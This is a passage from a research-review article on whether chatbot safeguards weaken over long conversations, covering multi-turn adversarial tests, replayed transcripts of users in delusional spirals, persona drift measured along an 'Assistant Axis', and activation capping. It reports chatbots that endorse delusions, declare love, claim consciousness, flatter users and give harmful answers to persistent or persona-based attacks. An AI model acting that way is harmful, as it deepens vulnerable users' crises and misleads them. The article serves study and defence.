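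The difference also determines whether shorter chats would help. If the rate is constant, Dana's risk is 18% whether she has one 200-turn conversation or splits it into 40 chats of five turns each, as Microsoft's first cap would have forced her to do. If the rate climbs during a conversation and resets with each new chat, splitting the conversation cuts her risk from 67% to about 20%.

The same caution applies to the 73.5% score that the Raines cite for GPT-4o in multi-turn self-harm tests. If OpenAI marked a conversation as failed whenever any of ten replies broke the rules, a constant failure rate of 3% per reply would produce about that score.

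Replies aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, and some questions and models are riskier than others. Failures therefore cluster in the same conversations. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn medical conversations with eight recent models and found unsafe advice in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second and 53.1% of third. At least one failure occurred in 71.6% of the conversations, compared with the 87% expected if failures were independent.

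### Three ways to test a conversation

Researchers can test long conversations by having a second model play the user. It reads each reply and writes the next message, so the conversation can run for as long as the researchers like, and both sides react to each other as they would in a real chat. But the user's messages change along the way, so if the replies get worse, the cause may be more effective attacks rather than the length of the conversation.

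The user's tactics can make a large difference to when a model fails. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) compared two kinds of simulated user in conversations about mental health, one that followed a set progression and one that adapted to the chatbot's replies. Both got the chatbots to overstep their limits in nearly nine out of ten conversations. The set progression took 9.21 turns on average, while the adaptive user mostly succeeded earlier. So if a model fails at turn 4 with one user and turn 9 with another, the gap doesn't show that conversation length weakened its safeguards faster in the first conversation.

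A fixed script removes this problem, because every model gets the same user messages in the same order, whatever it replies. But the messages in a script also differ in wording, so the test can't separate the effect of a message's position from the effect of its wording. In Jamil and Schmitt's scripts, the user first describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks about medication. In the two follow-ups, the user pursues the same aim in other ways, such as asking a hypothetical question or asking about someone else. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. These conversations had only three turns, though, and the failure rate jumped at the second message and dropped at the third, which looks more like an effect of wording than of length.

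A replay test gives a model an existing conversation up to some point and scores only its next reply. Anthropic has run tests like this, in which a newer Claude model takes over an older model's conversation. Researchers can keep the user's last message the same and vary how much conversation comes before it, so this is the best of the three designs for isolating the effect of length. However, because the tested model didn't write the earlier replies, a replay test can show how it responds at turn 150 of a conversation that has gone badly, but not how likely it is to end up in one.

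### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. In each conversation, a second copy of the same model played a user instructed to keep pursuing one of two harmful requests. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

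The researchers call a message's position in the conversation its depth, counting each message rather than each turn. The opening request is at depth 0, the first reply at depth 1, and the user's next message at depth 2, so depth 11 is the 6th reply and depth 101 is the 51st.

In the short conversations, each side wrote two versions of every message, producing a branching tree of 2,048 complete conversations. The researchers built ten such trees for each model and request. A full tree with 101 levels would be too large to generate, so they ran 2,500 separate long conversations for each model and request instead.

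| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | First | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Second | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Second | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | First | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Second | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of replies that were safe fell in all six cases, from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. Each percentage covers only the replies at that depth, so the larger number of replies in a longer conversation can't explain the fall.

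The share of unsafe replies could still rise from turn to turn even if the chance of a first failure never changed, because failed conversations would accumulate if a model that gave in once kept giving in. To rule this out, researchers need to measure the chance of a first failure at each turn among conversations that have had none so far. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses this measure for wrong answers over at most eight rounds, but Salmani and Lewis don't report it for safety.

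Their averages still give a rough idea. Across the six cases, the safe share fell from 96% at the first reply to 49% at the 6th, then to about 30% at the 51st. The early drop matches a loss of about one in eight of the remaining safe conversations at each turn. If that rate had continued and no model had gone back to refusing, almost no conversations would have been safe by the 51st reply. So either the models that kept refusing early on were less likely to give in later, or some models went back to refusing. The second does happen. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one.

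Most of the drop in safe replies therefore came within six turns, which is only a few pages of text. The user's persistence is a more likely cause of that early drop than the conversation's length. The slower decline over the next 45 turns is better evidence that length matters.

Salmani and Lewis also had Llama Guard label the simulated user's messages, to check whether the user had become more aggressive. The user's messages became safer. After about depth 30 to 40, roughly half or more of them counted as safe for much of the conversation, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. More openly harmful requests therefore can't explain the decline. But the researchers point out that a message that looks harmless may still serve the harmful aim. For example, a user might write "Can you add more detail?" after a page of dangerous instructions.

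They don't claim that length alone causes the decline, since the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all grow together. They call their results a proof of concept. The study used models much smaller than the best commercial ones and only two requests, which can't represent harmful requests in general. A single classifier labelled all the replies, and a long hostile conversation may have influenced its labels too. The models also ran without the outer safeguards of a consumer app, which might have blocked some of the unsafe replies.

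### Real conversations, replayed

Most people in long conversations with a chatbot aren't trying to break its rules. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses a replay test built from the transcripts of 18 people who experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots.

The researchers cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for clear examples of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring love for the user or discouraging self-harm. Eight of the researchers checked the candidates by hand. The final set had 589 different conversation histories containing 12,591 messages.

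At each user message in a history, the model being tested reads the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 reads this reply and everything before it, then rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the reply shows the behaviour in question. The researchers then discard the reply, so the next test uses only the real transcript. Each behaviour has its own cut-off, and a model's score is the percentage of its replies that reach it.

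To test the effect of conversation length, the researchers added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before the history. They did this only with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. In conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with the short history and 41.1% with 350 more messages, or about 175 turns.

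This resembles OpenAI's hotline example, but not all of these failures are dangerous. The test scores every reply in the history, including replies to messages that may not mention suicide, so a model can fail just by not repeating a warning. In the short-history tests, GPT-5.4 never encouraged or helped with self-harm.

A longer history might matter only because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To check, the researchers fitted this equation to each category of behaviour:

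chance of the behaviour = a + b × (extra messages ÷ 100) + c × (share of earlier replies showing it ÷ 10%)

The number b gives the change for every 100 extra messages when the share of earlier replies showing the behaviour stays the same.

| Category | Example | GPT-5.4's rate with the short history | Change per 100 extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Declares love for the user | 11.1% | Up about 6 points |
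| Delusional | Endorses a delusion or claims to have feelings | 15.6% | Up about 4 points |
| Discourages harm | Urges the user not to hurt themselves or others | 63.2% | Down about 4 points |
| Sycophancy | Calls the user's ideas historic | About 21% | No clear change |
| Facilitates harm | Encourages the user to hurt themselves or others | 0.4% | No clear change |

Not everything gets worse with length. GPT-5.4 flattered users about as much after a long history as after a short one, which fits the view that sycophancy can be present from the first reply. It also wasn't clearly more likely to encourage harm after a long history, though such replies were so rare that the test could have missed a small rise. The largest increase was in declarations of love and other claims of a special bond. Those replies are closer to manipulation than leaving out a hotline number is, because they can give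 a user a reason to keep talking.

The choice of model mattered more than the length of the history. GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations, failed to discourage self-harm in 70% of its replies with only the short history. GPT-5.4 did much better, even with 350 more messages in its history.

There are several reasons not to read the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% as a pure effect of length:

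- GPT-4o and other models wrote the earlier replies, and GPT-5.4 might never have taken a conversation to the same place. The equation allows for earlier examples of the behaviour it is measuring, but not for GPT-4o's general tone or any character it had adopted.
- Only messages with at least 350 others before them could enter the longest test. These came from deep inside very long conversations, so they may have been harder to answer well than the messages in the short test.
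- The self-harm histories came from just six people.
- The judge is imperfect. When the team compared GPT-5.1 with human labels on an earlier set of messages, it agreed with the majority about 80% of the time. It also had to read the long histories, so its own accuracy may have slipped as they grew.

The first of these partly supports the test, because when a company replaces the model behind an app, the new model may have to continue conversations that an older one began.

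The test may also understate the problem in real products, because it leaves out memory features and other parts of the app. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on the histories, 50.3% of its scored replies in the delusional category showed the behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. They expected a lower rate because they had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, but they think the lack of system prompts and memory, or differences between versions of GPT-4o, may explain some of the gap.

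### What the full chat logs show

The transcripts come from a larger collection that Moore, Anthis and colleagues had analysed earlier in 2026 in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The collection contains 391,562 messages from 19 people, in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067.

The researchers used a model to label the messages for 28 user and chatbot behaviours, and tested whether each behaviour predicted how much of the conversation remained. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

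This could mean that declarations of love keep people talking. Or long conversations might make a chatbot more likely to declare its love, which would be drift. A lonely or infatuated user might also both write more and invite romantic replies. The researchers stress that the logs show only correlations, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

The method also wasn't designed to detect drift. It compares messages by relative position, so it treats the 10th message of 20 the same as the 1,000th of 2,000. It can therefore show that romantic messages are associated with long conversations, but not that they become more common after a certain number of turns.

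The chatbot's replies also depend heavily on what the user has just written. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. Moore and colleagues calculated that baseline with the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and they acknowledge that its assumption of independence is inaccurate. If users become more affectionate over hundreds of messages, the chatbot's replies will probably change too, even if it would still respond to any given message in the same way.

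Judging by the logs, failure rates in a crisis can also be far higher than the 0.1% in Dana's example. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and in 9.9% of cases the chatbot then encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The researchers didn't break this figure down by conversation length. It also can't represent ordinary users, because all 19 logs come from people who reported psychological harm, or from their families.

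### Do these tests match the app?

Researchers usually test commercial models through a developer interface (API), which lets software send messages straight to a model. Dana uses an app, where the company adds its own system prompt, classifiers and other features. OpenAI offers developers versions of its models that are supposed to match the ones in ChatGPT.

In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) compared the two routes using 14 opening messages, mostly about mania, strange signs or conspiracy theories. They tested each opening on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was open to odd ideas but didn't introduce them. For the app, research assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand. Two of them graded each reply for four good behaviours, such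 as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. They also rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviours | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Good behaviours | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

A developer test would have made GPT-4o look much worse than the product people were using, and GPT-5 somewhat better. Researchers have no simple way to correct for this, because the error went in opposite directions for the two models.

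Results can also go out of date within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5 with those from a benchmark run in August through the same developer interface, with the same opening messages. Bad behaviours had outweighed good ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the good outweighed the bad.

GPT-4o's behaviour over the 20 turns is the most relevant to OpenAI's admission. At first, it escalated less and supported delusions less in the app than through the developer interface, but that advantage had disappeared after turn 15. It suggested seeking outside help most often at turn 4, and less often after that. A research assistant noted that in one conversation about mania, the chatbot calmed the user and recommended professional help during the first five turns, then "started to escalate rapidly" after about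 turn 7.

That is much like the failure OpenAI described, and it happened in the consumer product. But it is weak evidence about the effect of length, because there were only 14 conversations for each model and route, the two graders agreed only moderately, and the simulated user kept reacting to what the chatbot wrote. The conversations were also only twenty turns long, far shorter than those in the chat logs. In the same app, with the same opening messages, GPT-5 suggested outside help more often as the conversation went on.

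## Do all models get worse in long conversations?

No, the same long conversation can make one model more dangerous and another safer. As the conversation grows, it contains more text that can lead a model to respond unsafely, but also more signs that the user is unwell.

Three things can change as a conversation goes on, and they are easy to confuse. The user's condition may get worse, so later messages are harder to answer well. The text gets longer. The model's behaviour may also change, so it would answer the same message differently at turn 100 than at turn 1.

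### One conversation, five models

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer the same message differently after a long conversation. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

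The researchers then tested five other models on 12 new messages from Lee, such as a plan to stop his psychiatric medication. Each model answered every message with no history, after the first 50 turns of this conversation, and after all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk, such as confirming the delusion, and for safety, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
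|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change, risky from the first message |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safer and slightly less risky |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 after 116 turns. It denied having emotions or consciousness at first, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro at first warned Lee that his sense of tuning in to a signal could be a sign of an approaching crisis. After 50 turns, it still urged him to take his medication, but the reason it gave was that he could then keep cataloguing glitches in the simulation.

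GPT-5.2, by contrast, responded more safely after a long conversation, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. When Lee asked for experiments to test the simulation, it offered some if there was no conversation history. After 50 turns, it refused and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk. A single strange message could be philosophy or fiction, but 50 turns of the same belief make those readings much less likely. Nicholls and colleagues say the two groups of models differ in whether they treat earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate".

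More conversation history may help only up to a point. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 after 116. In a few later replies, it accepted parts of the delusion, for example telling Lee that "the ledger is real" while trying to talk him out of recruiting followers. Such a limit might help explain why GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often after the longer histories in *DelusionEval*, since even the short histories gave it some context.

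*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) had already described one conversation in which a model that had started to offer help kept offering it as the user's delusion grew. By turn 12, it was telling the user to call emergency services immediately. A model's own earlier replies can apparently keep it responding safely, just as they may have kept Bing declaring its love to Roose. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer even though the history they received was full of bad replies, so consistency with earlier replies can't be the whole explanation.

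Nicholls and colleagues can't attribute these changes to length alone, because Lee's beliefs also became more extreme between turn 50 and turn 116. They think an equally long but unremarkable conversation probably wouldn't do the same harm. They also used only one history and collected only one reply from each model to almost every combination of message and history.

### Fifteen models and a user who gets worse

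In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) compared more models, but the user's message changed as the conversation went on. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional man who slides towards psychosis. He first writes about stress at work and asks a question about data tracking. By day 10 he suspects that someone is targeting him personally, and on day 30 he is convinced that the chatbot is on his side.

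Four trained psychology students rated every reply on a four-stage scale. At the lowest stage, called naive engagement, the model treats the man's worries as factual questions about technology. At the highest stage, it consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem. The researchers counted this interpretation as stable once it had lasted three days in a row.

| Model | First clinical reading | Stable clinical reading | First advice to step away from the chatbot | Days with that advice |
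|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | Never | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 22 | Day 21 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Day 22 | Day 27 | Day 22 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 | 1 |
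| Claude Opus 4 | Day 24 | Day 27 | Day 25 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Day 26 | Never | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | Day 29 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues describe four patterns, each of which they consider potentially harmful:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted too early. On day 3 the man had mentioned only stress, a bad night's sleep and worries about being watched through his devices, and it was already advising him to stop using the chatbot. A tired person who had read too many articles about surveillance might get the same advice.
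- The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem but never advised a break from the chatbot.
- Six models, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the table, recognised it only from day 21 onwards, and most of them wavered.
- The last four models never left naive engagement. As the man got worse they gave him more emotional support, but the raters never judged that they had adopted a clinical reading.

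Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed none of these patterns. By day 10 they had settled on a clinical interpretation, and they kept advising the man to step away.

The late group may have been reacting to the man's claims about the chatbot itself, which safety training could plausibly cover, and not to three weeks of accumulating evidence. On day 21 he asks for the first time whether the chatbot is different from other algorithms, perhaps "more aware or independent". Claude Opus 4.1 switched to a clinical reading that day, and the other five did so within five days. To test this explanation, the researchers would have to send the day 21 message to a model with no conversation history, as Nicholls and colleagues did with theirs.

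The test is stronger evidence that the choice of model matters. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the problem, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was consistently interpreting the same scripted messages as signs of a clinical problem by day 9. But each model had only one conversation, and the man's messages did not change in response to its replies, so he came back slightly worse the next day even after good advice. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering his final message.

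### Recognising a problem without acting on it

A model can recognise a crisis and still fail to act on it. Once the GPT-5.1 models consistently interpreted the man's state in clinical terms, they comforted him and explained psychology to him, but stayed available as his helper. By then he believed that the chatbot was his secret ally, so staying available could have strengthened that belief.

There is also a case for staying in the conversation. Nicholls and colleagues warn that a user who feels dismissed may reject a referral or move to a more agreeable chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have avoided the choice by offering comfort and still advising a break on 23 of the 30 days, although Sterna and colleagues' raters agreed poorly on how much emotional support a reply contained. Neither study measured how real users respond.

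In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) more directly measured the gap between recognising and acting. They simulated 16-turn conversations in matched pairs. In both versions, the user grew more distressed and, in the last four turns, talked about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. In one version, the user also held a delusion, for example that the chatbot was a godlike being.

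When the researchers told the six models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in 94–100% of the last four turns without a delusion and in 88–99% of those with one. The delusion therefore had little effect on whether the models detected the distress, but in ordinary use it had a large effect on how some of them responded. OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, directed the user to help in 37.2% of its late replies when there was no delusion and in 8.3% when there was one.

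Two other small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, also intervened less when the user was delusional. Given the same material, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more. But Llama-3.3-70B still confirmed the delusion to some degree in 41% of its replies, compared with under 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model that can rate distress on request may not take it into account when nobody asks, but this explains at most part of the gap. Making the weaker models assess distress before each reply reduced how often they enabled harm in conversations without a delusion, but not in conversations with one.

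Aquilina and colleagues suspect that models build up "narrative debt", meaning that each delusional premise a model accepts makes it harder to intervene later. Longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer interventions in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44), but with slightly more in matched conversations without a delusion (+0.26). This is only a correlation, and a model that readily accepts delusions may also rarely intervene. Still, the average result was almost the same however quickly the user's distress escalated, which would be hard to explain if the main problem were time spent in a troubled conversation.

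### Warning signs scattered through an ordinary chat

If conversation history helps a model only when it contains clear evidence, the model may miss subtle signs. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this in June and July 2026 on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each test, a user asks for everyday help, such as with replying to a friend or making a meal from pasta and an egg, and gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One of the milder signs is "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

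Every conversation ran for 21 turns before scoring. The user either gave all five signs at turn 21 or gave one every five turns, starting at turn 1. Mental health support workers set the standard for a good final reply, which was almost the same in both cases. GPT-5.5 met it in 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 26–41% to 3–6%. The drops were much smaller for Claude Opus 5 (97% to 87%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (68% to 59%).

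GPT-5.5 did very well in Aquilina and colleagues' test, where the user's distress became the main subject of the conversation. It might also respond well if Dana wrote about her despair for 20 turns. But it might still miss the pattern if, while asking for recipes, she mentioned bad sleep at turn 1, skipped meals at turn 60 and cancelled plans at turn 120.

The 3% figure makes GPT-5.5 look worse than it was, since 71% of its replies to scattered signs at least suggested that the user might want support, though the support workers usually expected something firmer. Peart and colleagues also scored only the reply at turn 21, so a model would fail if it had told the user to see a doctor at turn 16 but didn't repeat the advice. And they switched off the models' reasoning, which might have helped them connect the signs.

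The length never changed, so none of this drop comes from a longer conversation. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues summarise, Kalinich and colleagues did vary the length, by inserting statements, some of them suicidal, after 0 to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts. Models flagged suicidal statements less reliably the later they appeared. This is better evidence for an effect of length than the tests with a deteriorating user, although a therapy transcript also adds emotional content.

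### What each test changes

The user's reaction can matter even when everything before it is the same. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, then copied each conversation at a key moment and continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal instead of accepting it, the chatbots failed to keep limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10–12 percentage points. More than 80% of the chatbots got worse. In a real chat log, this could easily look like an effect of length, because users can only push back after the chatbot has refused something.

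| Study | What the user writes | Length of the conversation | Same message after different histories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterna and colleagues | Gets worse every day | Grows to 30 turns | No |
| Nicholls and colleagues | The same 12 test messages | 0, 50 or 116 earlier turns | Yes |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Growing distress, with or without a delusion | 16 turns | No |
| Peart and colleagues | The same signs, together or spread out | 21 turns at scoring | No |
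| Mock and colleagues | Different reactions to the same exchange | Up to 20 turns | No |

Of these five, only Nicholls and colleagues' test can show that a model's answer to the same message changes with the conversation before it. But that conversation became both longer and more delusional, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

### Does drift level off?

A model that gets worse need not keep getting worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They measured how far the word probabilities of smaller models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, were from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn, with 0 meaning no difference. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style. They then fitted this equation:

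change in the gap by the next turn = a + b × current gap

If b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow, so the gap settles at −a/b, where the change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a stable gap of about 20.4.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same equation would give a value of b close to −1 if the gap varied randomly around a fixed average, with no drift. Without reminders of the task, the three models in the fit had values of −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The results are therefore about as consistent with a model that never drifted as with one that drifted and then stabilised. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns, and neither it nor the researchers' customer-service simulations tested safety.

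Nicholls and colleagues' results are a more relevant example, since most of GPT-5.2's improvement came within the first 50 turns and its safety score then levelled off near the top of the scale. The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured also slowed but didn't stop.

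## Does the model's persona drift, and what sets it off?

The tests with deteriorating users judged chatbots only by their replies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the models and measured how far each one had moved from its trained assistant character at every turn. They found that the models drifted mainly in certain kinds of conversation, and that the drift depended heavily on the user's latest message.

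### How to measure a character

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, these change with every word. They also differ depending on whether the model answers the same question in the role of a pirate or an accountant, so researchers can look for a pattern in the differences.

Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built their measure in four steps:

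1. They told each model to play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each role they used five versions of the instructions and 240 questions, which produced 1,200 answers.
2. They recorded the activations at a middle layer of the model as it wrote each answer. They threw out answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and averaged the rest.
3. They recorded the same model answering the same questions as its usual assistant character.
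4. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant.

The result is a list of numbers called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the list. A high sum means the model is close to its assistant character, and a low one means it is closer to the other roles.

The axis seems to capture something real. When the researchers looked for the largest difference among the roles themselves, they got nearly the same result in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant sat at the edge of the professional end. Pushing the activations away from that end also changed what the models wrote. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After the push,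 it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

### Four kinds of conversation

To track drift, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk about personal problems, and philosophical talk about AI. Each tested model had 100 conversations on each subject with each simulated user. The tested models had no system prompt.

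In coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended up well outside it. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users. A chatbot like these would probably stay close to its assistant character if Dana spent 15 turns on a spreadsheet, but it would probably drift if she spent them talking about her separation.

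Lu and colleagues used simulated users rather than humans, though, and two chatbots can change each other's behaviour. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When both sides were copies of the same model, the debates began alike but ended in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When the models differed, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. The simulated users may therefore have caused some of the drift that Lu and colleagues measured. But that wouldn't easily explain why the same simulated users set off so much more drift in therapy-like talk than in coding.

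### The latest message or the length of the chat?

Lu and colleagues then tested how well the user's latest message predicts the model's position in its next reply, using 15,000 user messages converted into numbers that represent their meaning. They measured this with R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect. R² was 0.53–0.77 for the position of the next reply, but only 0.10 for the change in position since the previous reply.

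These figures fit a model whose position at each turn depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. Suppose an emotional message from Dana puts the chatbot at 2 on the axis, and a practical question puts it at 8. If she sends two emotional messages in a row, the second changes nothing, but an emotional message after a practical question lowers the position by 6. The latest message therefore predicts the position well but the change in position badly. If every emotional message instead pushed the chatbot a little further from wherever it already was, the latest message should predict the change better.

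Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end. The models moved away from it when users revealed emotional vulnerability, asked for a particular writer's voice, pressed the model to reflect on itself or demanded a description of its experiences.

In one conversation, the drift reversed. The user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. Then the user asked practical questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts. Roose's question about a rake briefly had a similar effect on Bing's chatbot. If Dana's chatbot works this way, it may act like a devoted companion at turn 150 but should sound more like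 an assistant again when she asks how to descale a kettle.

This limits how much length itself could explain. The latest message leaves 23–47% of the variation in position unexplained, but that remainder also includes the effects of chance, the content of earlier turns and any meaning lost when the message was converted into numbers.

Length may still matter indirectly because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the latest message depends on the conversation before it. For example, few people tell a chatbot in their first message that nobody else understands them.

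The analysis also can't fully separate the effect of a message from the effect of the conversation before it, since a message about grief usually follows several others about grief. Nicholls and colleagues kept the message the same and found that the earlier conversation clearly mattered for some models. Fifteen turns may be too few to show how much it matters.

### From position to harmful replies

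A model that talks like a bard isn't necessarily dangerous, so Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis predicts harm, using two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, and the researchers recorded its position. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as one about running a ransomware attack. The researchers tried every combination, more than 1.2 million in all.

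Models further from the assistant end gave harmful replies more often, with a correlation of 0.39–0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies (the correlation squared). Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the role made a large difference. A model playing a demon gave more harmful replies than one playing an angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant end.

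The researchers assigned these roles deliberately, so the test doesn't show that gradual drift has the same effect. Their evidence for that is a few case studies. In one, a simulated user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience and became increasingly isolated, while Qwen slowly moved away from the assistant end. When the user vowed never to talk to anyone else again, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". It didn't encourage the user to turn to other people, and it missed a possible reference to suicide.

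### Activation capping

If drifting away from the assistant end allows harmful replies, preventing the drift should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method they call activation capping, which sets a floor for the model's position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the floor.

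Suppose the axis has a length of 1, the floor is 5, and an emotional message from Dana has moved the chatbot to 2. The difference is 2 − 5 = −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3 times the axis adds 3 along it, which raises the position to 5. If a practical question has moved the chatbot to 8, the difference is 8 − 5 = 3. The smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, so the method changes nothing.

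The researchers set the floor near the assistant's typical position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts, each combining an instruction to adopt a harmful persona with a harmful question. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of maths, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

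Even with the larger reduction, about a quarter or more of such prompts would still have produced harmful replies, since at least 65% did so without capping. The researchers also chose the settings partly by their results on these prompts, which may make the method look better than it is.

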